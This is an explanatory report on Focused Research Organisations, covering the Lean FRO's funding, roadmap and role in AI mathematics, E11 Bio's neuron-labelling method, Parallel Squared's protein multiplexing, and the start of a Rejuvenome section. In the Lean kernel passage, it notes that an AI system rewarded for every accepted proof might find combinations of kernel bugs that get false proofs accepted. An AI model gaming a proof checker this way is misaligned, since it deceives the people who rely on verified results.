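The second line therefore starts a proof by induction. The proof first covers n = 0, where the theorem becomes 0 + 0 = 0. That follows from the first rule, and `rfl` makes Lean check that both sides come out the same. The proof must then get from any number k to the next. The last line assumes that 0 + k = k, names this assumption `ih`, and adds one to both sides to get (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. By the second rule, the left side equals 0 + (k + 1), so the theorem also holds for k + 1. Repeating this step from zero reaches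 every natural number. Lean would have reported an error if the zero case were missing.

Commands such as `induction` are called tactics. Each is a small program that builds part of the detailed proof. A tactic may contain mistakes, and so may an AI system that chooses which tactics to use. Lean therefore passes the finished proof to its kernel, a separate program that only checks the steps. The kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to *The State of Lean* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026). Someone who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the rest of Lean or whoever wrote the proof. Lean can also export a proof so that other people's kernels can check it.

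In July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It relied on an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction. The developers issued a fix within an hour of that report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

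De Moura had argued in January that if several independent kernels accept a proof, it is very unlikely that they all did so because of a bug. That argument is reasonable for honest mistakes but weaker when someone is looking for bugs. According to the Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, an outside kernel called nanoda did not share the July bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. An AI system whose training rewards every accepted proof might find similar combinations by accident. The Lean FRO now plans a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean.

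Checking a proof with more kernels will not help if the author formalised the wrong statement. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) distinguishes "did I implement what I wrote down?" from "did I write down the right thing?" Lean checks only the first, so a person still has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it.

### From Microsoft Research to a non-profit

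De Moura worked at Microsoft Research for 17 years. Before Lean, he created Z3, an automatic solver that helped Microsoft find thousands of software defects. According to the Lean FRO (2026), Z3 was less useful for proving whole programs correct, because a small edit to the code could break the proof. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic reasoning with proofs that people build step by step.

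A company therefore paid for Lean's invention, but not for many people to work on it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that for several years the only other person adding code to Lean was Sebastian Ullrich, who had started on it as a visiting master's student. Meanwhile, Lean's users were attempting much larger projects. In late 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, challenged them to check a theorem he still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the main work by July 2021 and found that the proof needed only minor corrections.

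Mathematicians who relied on Lean for work like this wanted faster software, a complete manual, clear error messages and someone to answer their questions. Mathematics departments reward people for proving theorems, not for improving software, and the Sloan Foundation (2023) said in explaining its grant that the usual academic structures and incentives did not suit such tasks. A company that charged enough to cover its costs might have driven away the volunteers writing Lean's mathematical library.

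In autumn 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean, led by the professor Jeremy Avigad. A week later, Convergent approached de Moura and Ullrich. Unlike the centre, its proposal would give the software itself a team of engineers.

The Lean FRO (2023) announced its launch on 25 July 2023, with a five-year mission. Ullrich became head of engineering and de Moura chief architect. De Moura also joined Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, that year and does the FRO work in his spare time, according to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*. This departs from the 2020 proposal, under which core staff would work nowhere else. It doesn't seem to have stopped the FRO from getting things done, but it gives an Amazon employee a central part in deciding what Lean becomes.

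### Staff and donors

The FRO hired 11 people in its first year. It had 19 members by December 2025 and employed 20 engineers by June 2026.

Simons Foundation International gave $5 million towards the launch, and the Sloan Foundation gave $1,967,868. The Lean FRO also thanked Richard Merkin and the charity Founders Pledge in its first-year review, without listing amounts. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million, which pays for a principal engineer and four senior engineers to spend three years making Lean easier to use.

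Companies donated later, with Harmonic announcing a gift in February 2026 and Amazon in July. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* calls Amazon's gift the largest single donation in the FRO's history but gives no figure. The gift must be more than $5 million if the Simons and Gerko gifts each count as one donation.

The published gifts add up to about $12 million. Employing an average of 16 people for five years, at $200,000 to $300,000 per person-year, would cost $16–24 million. The FRO's budget is therefore at or below the bottom of Convergent's usual range, and the FRO probably relies a good deal on undisclosed gifts in its later years.

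### What the FRO promised and delivered

In its first year the FRO merged 1,545 changes to Lean and closed 406 reported issues. It had chosen five measures of success in advance. Monthly active users rose by 49%, university courses by 89% and software packages by 372%. The other two measures did not work, because the time needed to check a million lines was hard to interpret and the FRO could not reliably calculate how much extra work a formal proof takes. In its review, the FRO also admitted that the reference manual was unfinished and that the team had responded too slowly to new users.

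The Lean FRO's second-year plan was to address both problems, build a new website and create a way to divide large projects into modules. By January 2026, de Moura reported that the manual, website and module system all existed. Lean needed 3 gigabytes of memory to open its whole mathematical library, down from 6. The team had also replaced Lean's old compiler, a job it had promised to do only if time allowed, and released `grind`, a tactic that combines several methods of automatic reasoning.

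The third year went less smoothly. The table compares the Lean FRO's promises for the year to July 2026 with their status in its next roadmap, which starts that September.

| Promise for year 3 | Position at the start of year 4 |
|---|---|
| A release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library | Developers are still fixing old problems in fundamental parts |
| A code formatter in the main editor | Still to ship |
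| New notation for writing and verifying programs | Still to complete |
| A code generator that uses memory more efficiently | Design first, with implementation from early 2027 |
| PDF and interactive web output from Verso, Lean's authoring tool | Both work |
| A first version of an online workspace | Outside users are testing it |
| Sample connections to C, Rust and Python | A limited Python connection is public, with other languages to follow |

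Delays of this kind are common in software, and the hardest items on the list affect almost everything else in Lean. But announcing a product can change what volunteers do long before it arrives. In *Discussion*, Rothgang (2025) opened an online discussion of the third-year plan and asked within a minute or so whether work on formatting checks for the mathematical library was now "a bit of a waste of time". The formatter still had not shipped over a year later.

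The FRO has also replaced its annual plan with six-month roadmaps because, it says, its field changes too quickly for longer ones. The debugger, a tool for tracing faults in a running program, shows how its priorities have changed. The Lean FRO (2023) postponed it to concentrate on the first-year goals. In 2026 the FRO decided not to build one for now, saying that AI agents already find and fix many bugs. Convergent's preference for adjustable goals looks sensible here, and the published roadmaps let outsiders see each change.

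### Mathlib is a separate project

Much of Lean's value to mathematicians comes from Mathlib, a free library of definitions and proofs that volunteers, not the FRO, started in 2017. A new proof can cite any theorem already in Mathlib, just as a paper can cite an older paper, so the library saves more work as it grows.

By June 2024 Mathlib had about 1.56 million lines of code from more than 300 mathematicians. Two years later it had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. *CSLib* (2026), which introduces a similar library for computer science, calls Mathlib a key reason for Lean's popularity among research mathematicians.

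The FRO maintains Lean, the language Mathlib is written in, along with its kernel, compiler and basic tools. Its staff also help Mathlib's volunteers speed up the library and remove old code. Outside contributors improve Lean in turn. One release in 2025 cut the instructions needed to build Mathlib by 9.7%, and one such contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid, was responsible for 8.1 percentage points of that.

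Mathlib now has its own funding. Gerko's gift to the FRO was half of a $10 million donation, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports that the other half went to a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy, which Tom Kalil runs. Funders who credit the FRO with everything people do in Lean would also be crediting it with the Mathlib Initiative's work.

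### Who uses Lean

People had installed Lean's extension for the editor VS Code more than 100,000 times by September 2025 and about 143,000 times by June 2026. The FRO also counts 107,000 installations from a second extension store, which gives its headline total of 250,000. These figures don't measure how many people use Lean regularly, and someone who installed it from both stores may count twice. More than 900 new Lean projects appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the last quarter of 2025, a third more than in the previous quarter, and over 9,000 projects there depended on Lean by June 2026. Universities had taught more than 50 courses with it by May 2025.

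Programmers also use Lean. AWS has used it to verify Cedar, its language for setting permissions, and Microsoft is using it to verify parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library.

### How Lean became part of AI mathematics

An AI system can produce a long argument that looks convincing but contains a fatal mistake. If the system writes the argument in Lean, a computer can reject the flawed argument without a mathematician having to read it. Developers can also use Lean's checks to train the system through reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of proof attempt that succeed more likely. Google DeepMind used this approach to build AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

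AI can become good at mathematics without Lean. De Moura (2025) acknowledges in *The State of Lean* that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with ordinary written arguments. Harmonic reached it with Lean. But computer checking became more important as AI began to prove new theorems faster than specialists could read them.

In August 2026 OpenAI released new results on ten research problems. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, put the cost of finding all the solutions at roughly $2,000. The model that found the solutions then translated each argument into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to check the translation needs to examine 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages.

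On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an outside group rebuilt 592 modules of OpenAI's code and ran them through two independently written checkers, which accepted all 95,910 declarations. The group also found that OpenAI had not formalised a related claim about general computer circuits, so it wrote a Lean proof connecting that claim to the formalised result.

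Ten days later, in papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under stretching and bending also matches it smoothly, in the sense used in calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

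OpenAI gave two proofs, and formalised the one that counts solutions to certain equations from physics. The other uses a theory that Kim Morrison helped to develop as a research mathematician before working on Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that this second proof has no Lean version and jokes, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison published a plan for writing a Lean version and invited readers to set their own AI systems to work on it.

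Start-ups have built businesses on the same software. Harmonic was the first, in 2024, and Axiom, Logical Intelligence and Math, Inc. followed. Pramaana Labs appeared in June 2026 with $27 million from Khosla Ventures, more than twice the total of the FRO's published gifts.

### How much of this the FRO caused

De Moura told the Simons Foundation that Lean would be "impossible to run" without the FRO's money. The FRO increased the amount of engineering work on Lean. Two people once wrote nearly all of its code, but the project merged more than 7,500 changes between July 2023 and January 2026.

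It is harder to show that people chose Lean because of the FRO. Lean's main discussion forum opened in February 2018, reached 5,000 members in November 2021 and passed 10,000 in September 2024. It gained about 110 members a month in the first period and 150 in the second, but most of the second period came before the FRO started. Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to the current version of Lean in the month the FRO launched. AlphaProof's medal came only a year later, so Google DeepMind had presumably chosen Lean before the FRO could have influenced the decision much.

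Without the FRO, companies would probably have paid for some of the work. Amazon already employed Lean's architect and had its own uses for the software. But companies made their gifts to the FRO in 2026, when Lean's importance was obvious. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon might have paid for the features it needed and left the manual, new users' questions and Mathlib's memory problems for later. Carnegie Mellon's centre could have taken on some of these jobs, although it also had to fund research.

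AI developers also had other proof assistants to choose from, including Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. If Lean had become too slow, some would have switched, though they would have had to leave Mathlib behind. De Moura points out that Lean is the only proof assistant to rank respectably among general programming languages in a 2025 list by the analyst firm RedMonk. So Lean was ahead by then, but it was already drawing users away from its rivals before 2023.

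The strongest case for the FRO is that it prepared Lean for very large proofs. In July 2026 people working with AI submitted a 1.2-million-line proof about distances between points in a plane, more than half as long as all of Mathlib was in December 2025. Faster builds, lower memory use and independent checking matter a great deal at that size, and volunteers had not managed to make enough progress on them. The FRO probably did little to make AI companies choose Lean, but it made Lean much more useful after they chose it.

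### Capabilities, software and who benefits

Charities have paid to improve Lean, which now saves some of the world's most valuable companies a lot of work. This follows from the decision to make Lean a public good, since any restriction that kept OpenAI out would also make Lean harder for students and mathematicians to use. Companies give something back through money, code and published proofs. Amazon's Byron Cook and Shawn Bice argue that an open tool is also easier for customers and regulators to trust, and that Amazon gains from the libraries other people write.

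Dependence on those companies could still change the FRO's priorities. Its latest roadmap describes tools for AI agents as "strategically important", partly because "customers" have asked for them. It also includes work for Mathlib and teachers, so the FRO still plans to serve mathematicians. But outsiders would struggle to see a conflict if Amazon employed the chief architect and supplied much of the budget.

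Another possible concern is that charitable donors are helping AI companies to improve their systems. De Moura and Ullrich have been open about wanting to improve AI. In its June 2026 talk, the FRO argued that better tactics lead to shorter proofs, which make better training data and so better AI systems. Cook and Bice credit training on Lean proofs with helping models to reason more reliably about research problems. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably regard this as a harm, even if they welcome the mathematics.

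The main counterargument is that the same methods can make software safer. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Lean and Anthropic's Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. The work took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. If verification becomes this fast, programmers could remove security flaws that hostile people or AI systems might exploit. Signal Shot, a joint project of the FRO, the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, aims to verify Signal's protocol and code, and others have proposed FROs to secure software on a much larger scale.

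A proof about a program guarantees only what the program's specification states. In another experiment, an AI system converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only files that the program itself compressed, so it does not rule out problems with a malicious file that an attacker made by hand.

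The same difficulty affects proofs about AI agents. Amazon uses Lean to verify the policy language that limits what some of its agents can do. Cook argues that formal verification removes the risk of an agent having permission to do something its designers never intended, but it does so only if somebody has correctly written down what they intended. Even then, the proof covers only the software around the AI model, not the model's aims.

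So far Lean has probably done more for AI capabilities than for safety. A company can train AI on the results of Lean's proof checks immediately, whereas safer software requires people to write specifications, verify important programs and put them into use. The FRO's own work may favor safety more, because leading AI companies have made progress in mathematics without Lean, while the FRO has been doing basic engineering that software verification needs. For example, a verification tool called Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny, an established rival, but after FRO staff moved it to a new Lean framework, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 tests. Donors who care mainly about safety would have a better case for funding that work than Lean in general.

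### After 2028

The FRO must become self-sustaining by August 2028 and turn into a Lean Foundation, modeled on the foundations that support the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language. Sloan described this plan in 2023, before the FRO had done any work.

A permanent home makes sense for software that needs constant repair, but it also means continuing costs. Employing 20 engineers at the rates used above would cost $4–6 million a year, with no final product to end the work. Amazon has promised long-term support, but a foundation with several large contributors would be less vulnerable if one company changed its plans.

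The foundation could manage with fewer people if Lean changed less. De Moura promised in January that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library. The unfinished library and the compiler work planned for 2027 make that promise harder to keep. Large users want old proofs to keep working, while AI developers continue to ask for new tools, and the foundation will need enough money to satisfy both.

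## E11 Bio and Parallel Squared: two attempts to make a measurement much cheaper

Unlike the Lean FRO, E11 Bio and the Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) each set a numerical goal of making a laboratory measurement about a hundred times cheaper. E11 maps the wiring of brains, and PTI measures proteins.

To check a promise of cheaper measurement, you have to specify what the money buys, how good the result must be, and which older method to compare it with. NHGRI does this well in its figures for DNA sequencing, but E11 and PTI have mostly reported accuracy and speed, so outsiders have to work out the effect on cost.

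### Why brain maps are expensive

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them. A neuron's thinnest branches are too fine for an ordinary light microscope to separate, so researchers have usually cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and stacked the pictures in a computer. AI software then traces every neuron from one picture to the next.

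The software may lose a branch and break one neuron into pieces, or it may fuse two neurons that merely touch. People have to find and correct these mistakes by hand, which researchers call proofreading. MICrONS, a publicly funded American project, mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and collected 1.6 petabytes of data, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. E11's main preprint, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* by Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), notes that a release of about 1,500 corrected cells from that project took more than a million edits, or nearly 700 per cell. Some slices were also missing, and the software could not follow neurons across the gaps, so the MICrONS team had to reconstruct the tissue in separate blocks.

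A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) uses estimates from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to show what mapping one with electron microscopes might cost. The table compares those estimates with the savings Payne expects from E11's method.

| Step | Cost with electron microscopes | Saving E11 expects | Cost if E11 succeeds |
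|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10-fold | $30 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by AI | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | Nearly all of it | Depends on how many mistakes remain |

The first column of costs adds up to roughly $8–22 billion, so a hundredfold reduction would bring the total to $80–220 million. Imaging and AI tracing would take up $38–110 million of that. On any of these estimates, the cost of proofreading has to fall by well over a hundredfold to leave room for the other costs. Storage is also a problem. Payne estimates that keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so E11 expects to compress the images as they arrive.

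### How E11 labels neurons

E11's method, PRISM, gives neurons molecular labels so that tracing software does not have to rely on their shape alone. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares this to adding colour to a black-and-white subway map.

The researchers start with 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag. They put the genes for these proteins into modified viruses, one version per virus, and inject the mixture into a mouse's brain. Several viruses infect each neuron at random. One neuron might make versions 2, 7 and 11, while its neighbour makes 3, 7, 15 and 16. The proteins spread throughout the cell, including its thin branches. Each version is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible labels, excluding neurons with no tag.

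At least three weeks later, the researchers remove the brain, slice it and embed the slices in a gel. The gel swells in water until the tissue is five times its original size in every direction, so a light microscope can show details that would normally require an electron microscope. The researchers stain a few of the tags with antibodies, photograph them, wash the antibodies away and repeat the process with the next few. In the pilot study, 12 rounds of imaging recorded all 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.

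When the software draws the boundaries between neurons, it avoids joining neighbouring branches whose labels differ. It then joins nearby broken pieces whose labels match, even across small gaps in the tissue.

### What the pilot study found

Park and colleagues tested PRISM on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, 146 had at least one tag, and 80% of those had a label that no other cell shared.

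With PRISM, the software could follow a labelled neuron about eight times as far before making a mistake as with a single colour. The first step, finding better boundaries, produced a fourfold gain, and the second, joining the broken pieces, produced the rest. The number of corrections still needed after the first step fell from 1,466 to 690. The benefit of the second step seems to vary, because in a smaller test region it lengthened the error-free traces by only about 37%.

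It is hard to estimate how much money these gains would save. Park and colleagues compared PRISM with single-colour images from a light microscope, not with electron microscopy, so the eightfold gain does not apply directly to the Wellcome estimates. The number of corrections is the best guide to the cost of proofreading, and halving it falls far short of the reduction E11's target requires. PRISM also left half of the cells unlabelled. A full connectome has to include those cells, and Park and colleagues suggest combining PRISM with a stain that shows all of the tissue.

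Even if nobody ever maps a whole brain with PRISM, it is already useful for smaller projects, such as a study of a few dozen neurons. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but do not identify its proteins, whereas PRISM can do both. The team found about 9 million synapses in the pilot volume and discovered that certain large, thorn-shaped structures on a neuron's branch tend to be similar in size to their neighbours.

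### How far E11 is from a mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 50,000 times the volume of the pilot sample. In December 2024 Payne planned to increase both the volume and the diversity of labels roughly tenfold each year, and predicted a complete mouse connectome within five years. Five tenfold increases in volume would be enough, but on that schedule E11 would have needed to reach about one cubic millimetre by now.

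E11 Bio does not appear to have released a volume larger than its pilot. The preprint, which Payne had promised for early 2025, came out in September 2025. In May 2026 the newest post on E11 Bio's blog was from October 2025, and in July 2026 its home page still featured the pilot volume. E11 Bio may have larger, unreleased volumes, but on the public evidence it is behind schedule.

A larger volume also needs more labels. In simulations based on the pilot, only about half the cells in a group of 5,000 had a unique label. Two distant neurons can safely share a label, because the software only compares pieces that are fairly close together. But when the software has to bridge a large gap, it searches a wider area and is more likely to find the wrong match. Park and colleagues propose increasing the number of tags from 18 to 30, which would allow about a billion combinations.

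The baseline for the hundredfold target has also changed. In October 2025, Payne and colleagues wrote that E11 had "a clear path" to the target, and put the cost of tracing a mouse brain with existing methods at tens of billions of dollars. A hundredth of that is several hundred million dollars. Two months earlier, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay by Marblestone and Payne for the Washington think tank IFP, had compared a future price of about $30 million with an old projection of $1 billion, a 33-fold reduction. E11 could show how far costs have fallen by publishing the full cost of one finished cubic millimetre each year, including staff time and corrections.

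Marblestone and Payne argued in that essay that brain maps could make AI safer. Mammals have inborn circuits that steer what they learn by rewarding behaviour such as bonding and parenting. AI developers also train their systems with rewards, but they do not know which rewards would make a system reliably cooperative. A map of the brain's circuits might give them a design to copy. The essay proposed a $150 million FRO to map the brains of five small mammals in five years. The main objection is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what their signals mean or whether the same arrangement would work in a very different kind of system. The schedule is also optimistic, since the first year calls for mapping a volume a thousand times larger than the one in E11's pilot.

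### E11's partners and rivals

Deep Tech Week's *E11 Bio* estimated in May 2026 that E11 had 11–20 employees. At $300,000 per employee per year, a staff of that size would cost $3–6 million a year. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists the Schmidts, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation as donors.

E11 gives away most of what it makes. According to E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology*, universities and non-profits can order the DNA for all 18 tags from a public repository, and anyone can download the images and software. There is less evidence that other labs use them. E11 ran the pilot jointly with the labs of Rodriques, Boyden and Joergen Kornfeld, and Rodriques and Boyden had been involved since the idea of FROs took shape. When E11 released PRISM, it was still looking for early adopters.

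Other groups are working on the same problem. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google developed LICONN, which expands tissue about 16-fold and traces neurons with a light microscope, without genetic labels. A US public grant listed by HigherGov will fund a test of whether LICONN can work on regions larger than a cubic millimetre. The US government's CONNECTS programme aims to produce a wiring diagram of the entire mouse brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Meridial, one of the newest FROs, is working on synapses in living brains.

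E11 hopes to combine PRISM with some of this work, including LICONN and newer AI that considers a neuron's overall shape. But better AI may remove much of the proofreading without PRISM. Brain maps would then become far cheaper anyway, and donors who looked only at the price would give E11 too much credit.

### How PTI measures many samples at once

Human cells have genes for more than 20,000 proteins, McCarty writes in *How to Scale Proteomics*, a profile of PTI. Biologists can copy DNA until they have enough to read easily, but they have no way to copy proteins, so they need very sensitive instruments.

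Researchers usually measure proteins with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. They first cut the proteins into short chains called peptides and pump them through a narrow column, from which different peptides emerge at different times. The spectrometer measures the mass of each peptide, then breaks it up and measures the fragments so that the peptide can be identified. It ordinarily handles one sample per run.

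In autumn 2020, Jason Derks, a doctoral student in Nikolai Slavov's university lab, had dozens of samples to analyze, and each would have taken about two hours on a machine that the rest of the lab also needed. In *When one benefit brings about another*, Derks recalls that Slavov suggested marking each sample with a chemical tag of a different mass and running several together.

If three samples contain the same peptide, it leaves the column at the same moment for all three, but the tags make it appear as three separate peaks. The height of each peak shows how much of the peptide that sample contained. Derks, Leduc and colleagues (2021) presented a working version with three tags in *Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA*. This version measured about 8,000 proteins per sample in a run of about an hour, with accuracy comparable to separate runs, according to *Strategies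 for Increasing the Depth and Throughput of Protein Analysis by plexDIA*.

PTI opened in 2023, and Slavov and Derks continued the work there. According to the preprints collected in bioRxiv's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute*, PTI researchers screened 576 compounds and found a family of tags that made peptides easier to identify and came in nine different masses. The masses were closer together than before, so signals from different samples overlapped, and the team wrote a program called JMod to separate them.

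PTI then added a second method, timePlex. It starts several samples at staggered times, so that the same peptide reaches the machine at a different moment from each. Because the two methods are independent, their gains multiply:

- With neither method, a machine that completes 19 runs a day, each lasting about 75 minutes, analyses 19 samples.
- With nine tags, it analyses 19 × 9 = 171.
- With nine tags and three starting times, it analyses 19 × 9 × 3 = 513.

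### What the 27-fold gain means

Using nine tags and three starting times puts 27 samples in each run. Convergent's leaders have given two figures for PTI, nearly 30 times as many samples and 27-fold better cost-performance, and both almost certainly come from this number. Derks, McDonnell and colleagues posted the primary paper, *Increasing mass spectrometry throughput using time-encoded sample multiplexing*, as a preprint in May 2025. They reported analysing more than 500 samples a day this way and expected eventually to exceed 1,000.

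So 27 is the number of samples that share a run, not a measured cost ratio. The two differ because samples share only the machine time. Suppose it costs $100 to run a sample on its own and $20 to prepare it. Sharing the run among 27 samples cuts the machine cost to less than $4 per sample, but preparation still costs $20. The total falls from $120 to about $24, a fivefold saving, and the price of the tags would reduce that saving further. Cheaper preparation would therefore now do more to fulfill PTI's original promise than adding more samples to each run.

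Sharing a run can also make the results less detailed. PTI's clearest figures on this come from its preprint on the nine tags, by Specht, Yeh and colleagues. At 240 samples a day, the machine recorded 28,359 protein measurements in the time it would have taken to record 4,340 without tags, which is 6.5 times as many rather than nine. If they compared one nine-sample run with one single-sample run, each tagged sample averaged about 3,150 measurements, 27% fewer than an untagged one. They found no loss of accuracy in the amounts measured. A run with 27 samples is more crowded still. Derks, McDonnell and colleagues report that timePlex works for sensitive analyses, including of single cells, which is reassuring but less precise than a protein count.

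Slavov's university lab could already run three samples together before PTI opened, so PTI's gain is ninefold rather than 27-fold. To reach 100 samples in a run with three starting times, PTI would need 34 tags. In October 2025 three PTI researchers argued that chemists could make sets of hundreds of tags, using molecules about as large as those already on sale, but this was a design study, not a finished product.

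### Faster alternatives

Proteomics has improved quickly elsewhere. *SynchroSep-MS*, a 2025 paper on another way to run samples in parallel, notes that the latest machines can analyse two or three samples an hour in great depth without tags. That is 48–72 a day, so PTI's 500 is seven to ten times as many. *High-Throughput Label-free Single-Cell Proteomics Enabled by Multicolumn NanoLC* describes a two-column system that starts a new sample every five minutes, or up to 288 a day.

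Runs that short lose detail. In *High-Throughput Single-Cell Proteomics of In Vivo Cells*, going from 40 samples a day to 80 or 120 cut protein and peptide coverage by more than half. This is a good argument for tags, which let a lab keep its runs long and still analyse many samples.

But tags are also sold commercially. The instrument maker Bruker and its partners used nine commercial tags to analyse 1,080 samples a day, about twice PTI's number, with up to 1,500 proteins per cell. According to *UltraPlex-TMT*, this commercial family now allows 35 samples in a run. Unlike PTI's tags, the commercial ones give a given peptide the same mass in every sample until the machine breaks it apart. PTI designed its tags for data-independent acquisition, a type of analysis that measures many peptides at once and had lacked good tags. Nobody has compared all these methods on the same samples, so the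 daily totals are only a rough guide.

Other companies want to replace the mass spectrometer altogether. Nautilus Biotechnology's *Just published in Nature Methods* (2026) announced the company's large study of individual molecules of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease. If that approach becomes cheap, PTI's tags may be useful for only a few years.

### PTI's money, openness and users

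Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* lists only the Schmidts and Ken Griffin as donors to PTI. They committed $50 million to PTI and EvE Bio together, so PTI received $25 million if the two split it equally. PTI has at most 50 employees, according to *Parallel Squared Technology Institute*, an entry in the directory of MTEC, a medical research consortium.

JMod is open-source, and the timePlex data are in a public archive. *PSMtag* (Agius and Sipe, 2025) gives a labelling protocol that anyone may use and adapt. A lab also needs a supply of the tags, which are harder to copy than software.

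PTI works with academics and commercial testing laboratories. With outside researchers, it compared brain tissue from people with and without Alzheimer's disease and found 281 proteins whose amounts differed. In October 2026, it reported a new method that cuts proteins with several enzymes and is meant more for detail than speed. PTI used it to identify about 270,000 peptides per sample in tissue from people with Parkinson's disease. These studies show that PTI can use its tools on real problems, but regular use by labs with no connection to PTI would be better evidence that the tools have spread.

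### Whether the results needed an FRO

PTI makes a better case for the FRO model than E11 Bio does. A university lab had the idea and showed that it worked, but going further required a lot of engineering. In 2021 *Scaling Up Single-Cell Proteomics* predicted that the gains from parallel methods would multiply one another, and noted that some kinds of tag would take significant investment to develop. Screening hundreds of compounds and writing software to separate the signals suits a team of chemists and programmers better than a doctoral student.

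Companies also develop tags, because labs will pay for them, which weakens this argument. A company might eventually have produced something like PTI's nine. PTI probably added a few years' head start, free software and a published method.

The FRO model is harder to credit for E11's results so far. PRISM required virologists, chemists, microscopists and programmers to adapt their work to one another, much as the 2020 proposal described. But Rodriques's lab at the Francis Crick Institute in London led the imaging for the pilot, and a research institute and a company made comparable progress with LICONN without an FRO. E11's structure should matter more at the next stage, which is turning the method into a production line that works reliably on thousands of slices. E11 has not yet publicly shown that it can do this.

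Donors can also ask whether the savings exceed what they paid. If PTI cost $25 million and saved its users $50 a sample, they would have to analyse 500,000 samples to cover the cost. Four machines could do that in a year if each ran 500 samples a day for 250 days, so PTI could justify its cost with quite modest adoption.

The same calculation doesn't work for E11. Nobody was going to spend $8 billion on a map of a mouse brain, so reducing the price to $80 million would not save anyone the difference. The benefit would depend on how many funders were willing to pay $80 million for a map and on what researchers learned from the maps.

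## Rejuvenome and Forest Neurotech: what happens when an FRO stops or becomes something else

E11 Bio and PTI are still working on the problems they started with. But Rejuvenome, an FRO for testing combinations of anti-ageing treatments in mice, closed about a year after its launch. Forest Neurotech builds ultrasound scanners for the brain, and two of its three founders have since started a company, Merge Labs, with $252 million from investors. In both cases, outsiders can find out little about what happened to the work that donors funded.

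### Rejuvenome's plan

Several drugs and diets make laboratory mice live longer, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time. Fight Aging!'s *Details on the LEV Foundation's First Study of Combined Interventions in Mice* (2022) attributes this to the way patents interact with medical regulation. For example, a company that tested its drug together with a rival's would struggle to own the result.

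In October 2021 the Buck Institute, a Californian centre for research on ageing, announced Rejuvenome, a $70 million project. The institute's partner was the Astera Institute, a non-profit founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Over about seven years, researchers would give genetically diverse mice various treatments, alone and in combination. They would follow the mice throughout their lives, recording how long they lived, how well their bodies worked and how the molecules in their organs changed. Anyone could use the data free of charge.

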